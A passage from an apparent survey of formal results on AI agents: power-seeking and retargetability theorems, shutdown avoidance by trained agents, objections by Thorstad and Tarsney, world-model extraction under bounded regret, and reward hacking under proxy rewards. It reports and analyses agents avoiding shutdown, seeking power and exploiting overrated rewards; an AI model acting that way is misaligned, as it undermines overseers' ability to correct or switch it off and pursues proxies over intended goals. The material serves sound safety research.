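The retargetability result applies to any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed swap turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, by the same pairing argument as before, at least as many versions of any parameter make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

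Turner and Tadepalli also show how strong the tendency is. If n different swaps all redirect the procedure from A to B, and no two of them produce the same parameter, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. At the fork, one can swap the reward of "off" with that of room A, B or C, so the ratio for an optimal agent is at least three to one. This answers the earlier paper's open question of whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency.

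They prove that a wide class of procedures has the property. It is enough that the probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options, and that the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. Examples include:

- a satisficer, which chooses at random among the options above some threshold;
- a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a "temperature";
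- an agent that samples a few options at random and takes the best of them;
- a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of the options. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers.

The next table shows the results of applying several procedures to the fork under all 24 assignments of the original rewards (own calculations). The last three procedures are not retargetable in general.

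| Procedure | More likely to stay on | More likely to switch off | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best option | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Choose the worst option | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Satisficer that accepts any reward above 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Choose at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch off | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Switch off if this loses at most 0.5 in value | 12 | 12 | 0 |
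| Switch off if this loses at most 5 in value | 6 | 18 | 0 |

(In the last two rows, the agent enters the best room if it doesn't switch off.)

An agent that always chooses the worst option performs as badly as possible and still tends to stay on, because "off" is the worst option in only six of the 24 assignments. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent that always switches off "stubborn". It can't be retargeted, because changing the reward function has no effect on it.

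The last two agents are ε-optimal, with ε = 0.5 and ε = 5, but they choose "off" whenever their tolerance allows. The agent with ε = 5 reverses the tendency, and the agent with ε = 0.5 also does so for some other rewards. For example, if the four rewards are 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.10, it switches off under 18 of the 24 assignments (own calculation). An agent can therefore be nearly optimal without being retargetable, and a retargetable agent can be far from optimal, so a bound on ε does not determine whether the power-seeking theorems apply.

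Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that under mild conditions, a procedure that converges to a retargetable one shows the same tendency after a finite time. For example, value iteration, a standard method that computes an optimal policy by repeated approximation, should tend to produce power-seeking policies if it runs long enough.

The conjecture does need some conditions. Suppose an agent at the fork switches off whenever doing so loses at most ε, and ε shrinks over time. For any given rewards without ties, the agent eventually behaves optimally. But as long as ε is above zero, some rewards are so close together that the agent switches off under 18 of the 24 assignments (own calculation), so no finite time is long enough for all reward functions.

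### Learning algorithms and Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli treat power-seeking as a property of an agent and retargetability as a property of the process that produces it. For a learning algorithm, the parameter is the reward function used in training, so retargetability depends on whether training with swapped rewards would produce an agent that behaves differently.

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge as an example. In this Atari game, a player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player first chooses among five actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose a simple learner tries the five actions many times, sometimes at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least four times as many reward assignments favour one of the other actions as favour the ladder.

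This result concerns actions, and a tendency to choose certain actions can conflict with a tendency to reach certain outcomes. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder immediately. A procedure that responds only to rewards attached to actions tends to choose one of the other four actions, and the player dies, whereas a procedure that responds to rewards attached to later outcomes tends to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of retargetability as less worrying but also less useful to designers.

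The outcome here is what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the player could be in other rooms with many combinations of points and items. If N times as many screens require leaving as require staying, an agent that maximises the reward for the final screen leaves under at least N times as many reward assignments as it stays under (with N rounded down).

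A real learning algorithm has to discover these possibilities. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the reward is a weighted count of the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever the weights are, so it isn't retargetable in this way. The reason is the same as for the agent that couldn't find two rare actions.

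Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room to collect the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes it leave to get the sword. An exactly optimal agent that could hold both items at the end would leave under either weighting, so the swap matters only for an agent that collects just one of them. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for such games, explores even better and is probably even more retargetable.

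Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds generally, because people value a learning algorithm for its ability to accomplish whatever task they reward. If so, failures of exploration explain why today's agents don't show the tendency more often, and better algorithms will make it stronger. Their support is a semi-formal argument about one game, and they don't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

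### Goals compatible with training

Swapping rewards may turn a reasonable training signal into one that no designer would use. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar therefore consider only swaps that leave the training rewards unchanged.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training, meaning an internal representation of which outcomes to favour and which to avoid. Many goals may fit the rewards the agent received, and these form what they call the training-compatible goal set. They then suppose that training selects one of these goals uniformly at random, and that the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. They show that one can retarget the agent away from shutdown without changing its rewards in training. The theorem on retargetable procedures then implies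 that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose an agent reaches a fork with four options it never saw in training, one of which is "off". The values its learned goal gives these options had no effect on its training, so swapping them produces another training-compatible goal. If all such goals are equally likely, "off" is the best option in a quarter of cases (own calculation). But if training had included "off" and rewarded the agent for choosing it, many of these swaps would no longer fit the training rewards.

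This brings the theorem closer to trained agents, but it needs new assumptions. An agent might not learn a goal in this sense. If it does, the training process may favour some compatible goals over others, for example because they are simpler or closer to what the agent learned earlier. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly criticises the result for replacing one idealisation, the optimal agent, with another, the training-compatible goal. Turner himself has since argued against inferring the behaviour of trained policies from results about optimal ones.

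### Thorstad's objections

In a working paper and then in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether the power-seeking theorems support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that justifying this fear takes much more than showing that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the fear, a theorem would have to show that many agents are likely to pursue power even if doing so disempowers humanity. The theorem about shutdown shows at most that agents resist being switched off. That helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent from taking control, but not why the agent would seek control.

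Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say that no one has yet formally explained when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

Thorstad also questions whether the number of states predicts behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent can stay in any of 97 Dreamland states or in one of three rooms outside it, an agent that maximises average reward enters Dreamland for 97 per cent of random reward functions (own calculation). If the theorem's defenders accept this prediction, designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, they concede that the number of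 states does not predict behaviour.

One can reply that options should be counted by the number of outcomes the agent's goal distinguishes. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, rewards depend on the items the player holds, so two screens with the same items get the same reward. Similarly, if a goal depends only on features shared by all dream states, those states all get the same reward, and Dreamland counts as one option. This reply preserves the theorem, but counting an agent's options then requires knowing which features its goal depends on.

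Thorstad's last objection is that swaps don't affect what an agent does. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even if most rearrangements of these values would lead it to stay on. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to a person who helps an old lady across the street. There are many ways to harm her and only one to help, but that doesn't make it luck that the person helps. He expects that an intelligent agent with reasonably good training would likewise be unlikely to end up with reversed values.

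Turner and colleagues also recognise that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some rearrangements are more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this, since they swap only goals that fit the training rewards. The dispute then depends on how much training reveals about behaviour in new situations, an empirical question that none of these theorems addresses.

### Tarsney's results on power without rewards

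In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument with a more general model. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and it always maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally.

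In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. He applies this to survival, which leaves more possibilities open if a surviving agent can produce the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

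This argument largely avoids the objection about swaps, because it shows that survival is at least as good for *every* utility function. But an agent that prefers the outcome of being off loses nothing by switching off immediately. The argument also assumes that surviving carries no penalty and that the agent can still get the same outcome later. The second assumption is false at the fork, where entering a room permanently rules out "off".

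Tarsney proves that a random agent will, with probability 1, choose a position that expands its possibilities in every direction. This result depends on exact maximisation. Suppose extra resources let the agent move up to 5 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, this raises the agent's expected utility by at most 0.05. An exact maximiser always takes the resources, but a 0.05-optimal agent may decline them whatever its goals (own calculation).

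Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With ten outcomes, his proof uses the following two positions:

- In the first, the agent excludes one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random.
- In the second, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

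An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one prefers to exclude that outcome, because doing so raises its expected utility from 0.92 to 1. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, because doing so raises its expected utility from 0.11 to 0.25. We can't say which preference is more common without knowing something about how agents acquire their goals.

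Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is an exception. Almost every utility function favours it over a position with little influence, and the gain can be large enough that the conclusion also holds for nearly optimal agents. For example, an agent that can otherwise expect a utility of 0.3 gains almost 0.7 if acquiring this power does not itself reduce utility, so declining it would exceed any tolerance ε much below 0.7. An agent that can already expect 0.97 gains at most 0.03 and may decline if its tolerance is 0.05 (own calculations, using the criterion G).

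Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options. He also notes that one agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce another's. If each member of a group would accept whatever pizza toppings another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

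Tarsney does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals, and he leaves open whether designers will find it hard to give agents the goals they intend. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, and so might decline even a position that expands its possibilities in every direction. But he considers such an aversion no more likely than an attraction to power when nothing is known about an agent's preferences, so the weaker tendencies might remain.

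## World models: theorems proved from a bound on regret

The power-seeking theorems replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability. Another group of theorems relaxes the assumption instead, requiring only that an agent's regret stay below some limit. These theorems show what the agent must have learned about its environment.

These theorems bear on a dispute over whether an intelligent agent needs a world model, meaning an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Some agents learn such a model explicitly and plan with it, while model-free agents learn directly which actions work. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model.

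### Adapting to changed environments

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published the first of these results in 2024, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They considered an agent that must perform well under many changes to its environment, such as forcing a variable to take a new value. An agent that is optimal under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which describes how some variables influence others. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version with bounded regret, in which an agent with low regret across the changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

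An invented example shows why allowing some regret makes the model recovered from an agent's choices less precise. Pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability p. An agent bets on whether the lamp will light and wins 1 if it is right. We then make the power fail with a known probability q, so the lamp lights with probability (1 − q)p. As q rises, an optimal agent bets on "lit" until this probability falls to 1/2. If it changes its bet at q = 0.375, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. But an agent whose regret may be as high as 0.1 can change its bet anywhere between (1 − q)p = 0.55 and 0.45. If it changes its bet at q = 0.375, we then know only that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88.

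The 2024 theorems make strong assumptions. Yamin and colleagues note that the agent receives a label for the environment it is in. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that the policies are deterministic and that the regret bound applies in the worst case, not on average.

### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Their environment is an MDP with finitely many states and no rewards or discounting, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes traps, and also the fork, where every choice is permanent.

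A sub-goal specifies states to reach, or actions to take in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal that chains n sub-goals has depth n. Goals can be joined by "or", as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's policy is deterministic, and its relative shortfall is at most δ on every goal up to depth n.

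The proof uses either-or goals to measure a transition probability. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent has to return to s and take action a there N times, and each arrival at s′ counts as a success. It can achieve the goal in two ways:

- take action a at the very start, and then get at most k successes;
- take some other action b at the very start, and then get more than k successes.

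The agent can't influence the number of successes, so its first action is a bet on whether that number will exceed k. The next table gives the odds for P = 0.3 and N = 10 (own calculations).

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | δ needed to allow the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
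| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and on "at most k" from k = 3. Dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of 3/10, which in this case is exactly right. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of N × P.

An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because none of the worse bets in the table is close enough to the better one. An agent with δ = 0.9 can switch at other points, but it must still bet on "more than k" at k = 0 and on "at most k" at k = 5. Its first switch is therefore between k = 1 and k = 5, inclusive, and the estimate of P is between 0.1 and 0.5.

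The proof uses nothing but the agent's first action, so a bound that applies only from the initial state is enough.

### Depth in exchange for exactness

A goal with N repetitions has depth 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate extracted from an agent with depth n and shortfall δ differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, which allows 25 repetitions, this gives the following limits (own calculations):

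| δ | Limit from the theorem | Largest error these goals allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.14 |

The last column comes from working out the odds for every k, as in the previous table. The theorem's limit is looser because its proof uses an inequality that holds for any probability distribution. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks like δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

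The formula depends on n and δ only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ), so greater depth can offset a large shortfall in success rate. If an agent achieves goals of depth up to 501 at a tenth of the best possible success rate, the theorem guarantees the same accuracy for its model as for that of an exactly optimal agent limited to depth 51 (own calculation). For any fixed δ below 1, the error tends to zero as n grows.

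By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is exactly optimal for every one-step goal (reaching certain states at the next step), its policy sets no limits on any single transition probability. The agent has to know only which action is best, not how good that action is. Suppose one button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. An optimal agent presses the first button, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50. It might even do so if they were equal, since it can break ties either way.

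The longer goals yield a numerical estimate of P because they compare P with a known fraction, k/N. An agent that can pursue many deep goals moderately well must therefore contain more information about its environment than one that pursues one-step goals perfectly.

### An experiment with agents that break the bound

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions and then planned with it. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, not their models.

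At every amount of experience and every depth tested, the agents had a shortfall of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were nevertheless fairly accurate. The table gives the average error in the transition probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
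| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The type of goal probably explains the shortfalls of 1. Richens and colleagues used a simpler goal for this experiment, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. An agent that overestimates P by 10% overestimates its chance of 100 successes in a row by a factor of about 14,000 (own calculation), so it can have a good model and still choose an option that is almost certain to fail.

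The errors that remain at large depths seem to come from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of 0.032 (own calculation), almost exactly the error found in the experiment. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent's shortfall is bounded when judged by its own model, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

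The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model from behaviour alone, even when the worst-case bound fails. But these agents were built with explicit models, so the experiment does not test whether model-free agents acquire one.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes two of the assumptions. One is that the agent's policy is deterministic. A stochastic agent can hedge between the two bets, so the theorem for such agents requires δ < 1/2.

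Below that limit, the agent must favour the better bet only if that bet's chance of success is above 1/2 + δ/(2(1 − δ)). This threshold is 62.5 per cent for δ = 0.2 and 83.3 per cent for δ = 0.4. When the bets are closer than this, nothing can be inferred from the agent's choice, so the switching point is harder to locate. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound on the error rises from 0.105 to 0.189 if δ = 0.1, and from 0.129 to 0.277 if δ = 0.4 (own calculations). Part of the increase comes from the method of proof, since the bound rises from 0.100 to 0.176 even at δ = 0, where the agent is exactly optimal and gains nothing by randomising.

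The second assumption is that the agent always observes the true state. Cifuentes proves that the result for stochastic agents holds without this assumption, even for an agent that receives the same observation in every state. After its first action, such an agent can achieve the goal by moving at random, since it will eventually take action a in state s often enough, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. But it still has to know P to bet well with its first action.

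This result depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states, so somebody other than the agent must be able to tell whether it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The goals also have no time limit or discounting. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

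A further theorem requires the agent to be good at a narrower range of goals. The goals in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, one for every order in which successes and failures can occur. Cifuentes uses only goals with two alternatives, like those in the experiment. If P = 0.3, for example, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices imply that P is between 0.276 and 0.318 (own calculations). The error shrinks roughly as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the earlier general bound shrinks as 1/√n.

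However, the simpler goals make the relative bound much more demanding. In the original goals, the better bet always succeeds at least half the time. By contrast, a run of 25 failures at P = 0.3 occurs only about once in 7,500 attempts (own calculation). An agent with a relative shortfall of 0.1 must choose well even between two outcomes this unlikely.

### Average regret in place of the worst case

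Nayebi replaces the worst-case bound with an average over goals, which even the agents in the experiment could satisfy. The main tool is a lemma about a single bet. Suppose an agent puts probability w on the worse of two options. Then its relative shortfall is

δ = w × (difference between the two chances of success) / (the better chance)

If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, then δ = 0.75w, so a shortfall of 0.03 means the agent makes the wrong bet 4 per cent of the time. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the same shortfall lets it bet wrongly 77 per cent of the time (own calculations). The bound ε/Δ on the number of wrong actions is likewise strict only where each mistake loses a lot of reward.

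To apply the lemma to an average, one chooses a margin m and treats a bet as clear if the better option's chance is at least 1/2 + m. Nayebi shows that for an average shortfall δ̄ over the either-or goals, the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most

√((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)) / √N + δ̄(1 + 2m)/(4m)

plus a term proportional to 1/N. With m = 0.25 and δ̄ = 0.02, this comes to 0.117 for 400 repetitions and 0.039 for 40,000 (own calculations, leaving out the last term). The theorem covers stochastic policies and has no requirement that δ stay below 1/2 on each goal.

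However, greater depth no longer removes the error, because the second part of the formula stays at 0.03 however large N is. An agent that was completely wrong about one transition in fifty and right about all the others would have an average shortfall of at most 0.02 at any depth, and nothing would force it to correct the mistake.

Averages can also hide a complete lack of knowledge in large environments. With 1,000 states, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to 1, so they average 0.001. An agent that always bets on "at most k" then has an average shortfall of only about 0.001 on deep goals. The model extracted from it is useless because it assigns zero probability to every transition, but its average error is only 0.001 (own calculations). For partially observed environments, Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring the tests to include enough clear bets on each side.

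In those environments, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce certain observations. If its average regret is low, it must bet correctly in most clear cases, but its bets don't reveal the probabilities, because it bets the same way whether an event has a chance of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which an optimal agent always places the same bets although some of the probabilities differ.

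Nayebi's remedy is to let the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat the choice with K different lotteries. The mean squared error of the estimated probability is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For an exactly optimal agent and a single lottery, this allows a typical error of 0.5, so the choice reveals only which side of 1/2 the probability is on. For an agent with an average shortfall of 0.01 and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.15 (own calculations). The lotteries serve the same purpose as the count k, even for events one step away. Depth is therefore unnecessary as long as the goals contain some known standard of comparison.

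### Memory of which environment the agent is in

Yamin and colleagues return to agents that face several environments, but here the agent doesn't know which one it is in. It has to infer this from experience and keep the answer in memory.

Their first theorem concerns two environments that require different actions in the same state. Suppose every sufficiently good policy reaches that state, at a step no later than T, with a probability of at least ρ, and that a wrong action there costs at least Δ in value. If the agent's memory is the same in both environments, it chooses its action with the same probabilities in both, so in at least one of them it errs at least half the time. Seen from the start, this loses at least

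½ × ρ × γᵀ × Δ

An agent whose shortfall ε is below this threshold in both environments must therefore have a different memory in each. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.20 if the agent reaches the state after 20 steps and 0.0025 if it does so after 459 steps (own calculations). An agent that is nearly optimal when measured from the start can thus forget a distinction that matters only later.

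A second theorem shows that one can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to estimate the values of a range of test goals. This is an assumption about the memory itself, so near-optimal behaviour alone does not guarantee a reconstruction.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate both theorems with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent's goal is to reach the end of one arm. In half of the environments, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped. They trained each kind of agent for 5,000 episodes, with eight random seeds:

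| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Window of recent states and actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told which controls apply | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, told which controls apply | 0.78 |

An agent without memory can only guess, so it succeeds at most half the time. The theorem explains this ceiling, but the agent's much lower success rate of 0.19 came from poor learning, as it often ran out of time at the fork without choosing a branch. The recurrent networks also had trouble learning, and one reached only 0.78 even when it was given the answer.

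Testing the agents' memories directly is more informative. Yamin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, it did no better than chance for any agent, because the corridor gives no evidence about the controls. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time for the agents with memory and 50 per cent of the time for the agent without memory. A second network predicted the next state at the fork from the memory of the states-only recurrent agent. It was wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome.

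The first visit also shows a limit of the theorem, which compares the agent with a policy designed for the agent's actual environment. An agent can't remember evidence it hasn't yet received, so no agent in ForkWorld can have a shortfall small enough for the theorem to apply at the first visit.

### What a competent agent may not know

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a positive shortfall or a limited depth need not learn rare transitions. With 25 repetitions, an optimal agent always bets that there will be no successes if P is below 2.7 per cent, so it bets the same way whether P is 2 per cent or zero. If P is one in a million, an optimal agent bets on at least one success only when there are more than about 693,000 repetitions, and a deterministic agent with δ = 0.5 can keep betting on none up to about 1.1 million (own calculations). An agent can therefore be competent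 at a very wide range of goals without knowing how likely a rare accident is.

Nayebi stresses that these theorems also don't show that an agent represents distinctions that none of the goals test. Suppose two variables in the environment always change together. An agent can plan optimally for any goal without knowing which one causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. The difference matters only if someone intervenes on one of the variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

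Transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If each of two drugs cures half of all patients, they may cure the same half or opposite halves, so a patient whom one drug failed to cure might or might not have been cured by the other. Nayebi proves that even knowing the effects of every action exactly is generally not enough to answer such questions.

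Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model is reliable only if the agent is competent at the test goals, and confirming its competence at the either-or goals amounts to measuring P directly. The method would therefore be most useful when people can infer the agent's competence from its performance on other tasks.

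The theorems also prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent might look up its answers to the either-or goals in an enormous memorised table. One could still extract an accurate model from those answers, even though the agent never uses one to make predictions. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner may violate the regret bound, and its choices may then reveal little about that model. Richens and colleagues note that methods that examine an agent's internal activations might still find the model.

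## Nearly optimal for a slightly wrong reward

The guarantees so far measure an agent's shortfall by its own reward function or goals. Designers often can't write down the reward function they intend, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, which they specify by hand or learn from data. An agent that is nearly optimal for the proxy may still be far from optimal for the intended reward.

### Errors that are small everywhere

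Suppose the proxy and the intended reward differ by at most η for every state and action. Over a whole run, the discounted differences add up to at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so any policy's values under the two reward functions differ by at most this amount. This bound is a special case of the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in a form that also allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

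Now let π be ε-optimal for the proxy, and let π* be optimal for the intended reward. Then

intended value of π ≥ proxy value of π − η/(1 − γ)

≥ proxy value of π* − ε − η/(1 − γ)

≥ intended value of π* − ε − 2η/(1 − γ)

The error counts twice because the proxy may assign too high a value to π and too low a value to π*. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the designers lose at most 2 from the wrong reward, on a scale where the largest possible value is 100. Tětek and colleagues found a limit of the same form for agents with slightly wrong utilities.

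The loss can come close to this limit. At the fork, where γ is 0.9, a proxy that underrates room A by 0.025 per step and overrates "off" by the same amount makes the two look equally good. An agent that is exactly optimal for this proxy may switch itself off and lose 0.45, compared with a bound of 0.5 (own calculation).

Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. According to a general bound in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), underestimates do little harm if the proxy's reward for at least one good option is about right, but a single large overestimate can cause high regret. For example, if a proxy gives room B a reward of 0 instead of 0.30, the agent still enters room A and loses nothing, but if it gives room C a reward of 1 instead of 0.10, the agent enters C and loses 6.75.

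Even when η is small everywhere, the bound may allow the worst possible behaviour. It measures errors relative to the range of rewards, which may be much wider than the range of average rewards that policies can achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states. The agent starts in a common state, which has a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to a goal state with a large reward. From the goal state it returns to the common state.

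Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a thousand. The best policy keeps heading for the goal and earns 0.099 per step on average, while the worst stays in the intermediate state and earns −1. If the proxy gives the intermediate state 0.2 instead of −1, staying there earns 0.2 per step by the proxy, twice as much as heading for the goal. The worst policy under the true reward is then optimal under the proxy, although the error of 1.2 is only about 1 per cent of the range of rewards. The bound for average rewards, 2η, still holds, but it allows a loss of 2.4 per step when the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1 (own calculations).

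Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of error to be common, because people value many things as means to something else. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. If people choose between states according to where those states lead, but the learning method assumes that they compare immediate rewards, the method can learn long-term values instead of rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their environment, an agent that optimises such a learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever.

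### Errors that are small on average

Designers can rarely check a learned reward function everywhere, so they usually measure its average error on test data from the same source as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the expected test error is sufficiently low, regret is low even in the worst case. However, it also proves that for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can still lead to a policy with large regret.

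These results are compatible because the data determine how low the average error must be. If the average error is d, the error in a situation that makes up a share p of the data can be as high as d/p, as with an average loss over start states. We can therefore use d/p as η in the bound above, where p is the share of the rarest situation. With 1,000 equally common situations and γ = 0.99, the average error must be at most 0.00001 to limit the extra loss to 2 (own calculation).

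If some situations are much rarer, an agent can lose a lot even when the average error is tiny. Suppose room C makes up one in 10,000 training examples, and the proxy gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0.10 but is right about everything else. The average error is only 0.00009, but an agent that optimises this proxy enters room C every time and loses 6.75 out of a possible 7.65. After the fork, the error is 0.9 at every step (own calculations).

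Optimisation therefore changes which states the agent visits, and so which of the proxy's errors matter. The test error was low because the people or policies that produced the data rarely entered room C, but the agent seeks out the room because the proxy overrates it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Further optimisation makes the model favour unfamiliar outputs, for which the proxy mostly measures superficial signs of quality.

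A reward function that is wrong at only a few transitions can make a poor policy optimal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) constructs three proxies, each of which adds a bonus to only three state-action transitions. The optimal policies for these proxies rank at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles by intended return. The bonuses are deliberately large enough to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such errors arise by accident.

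An agent that is nearly optimal for the proxy may do better on the true reward than an exactly optimal one because it hasn't discovered room C. But this advantage disappears once a better learning algorithm finds the room.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy reward can be safe however an agent optimises it. They don't assume that the agent finds the optimal policy, because training often ends with a suboptimal one and the policy can also improve suddenly.

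Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal. If a proxy reward and the intended reward are unhackable, switching to a policy in the set with a higher expected proxy return can never lower the expected intended return.

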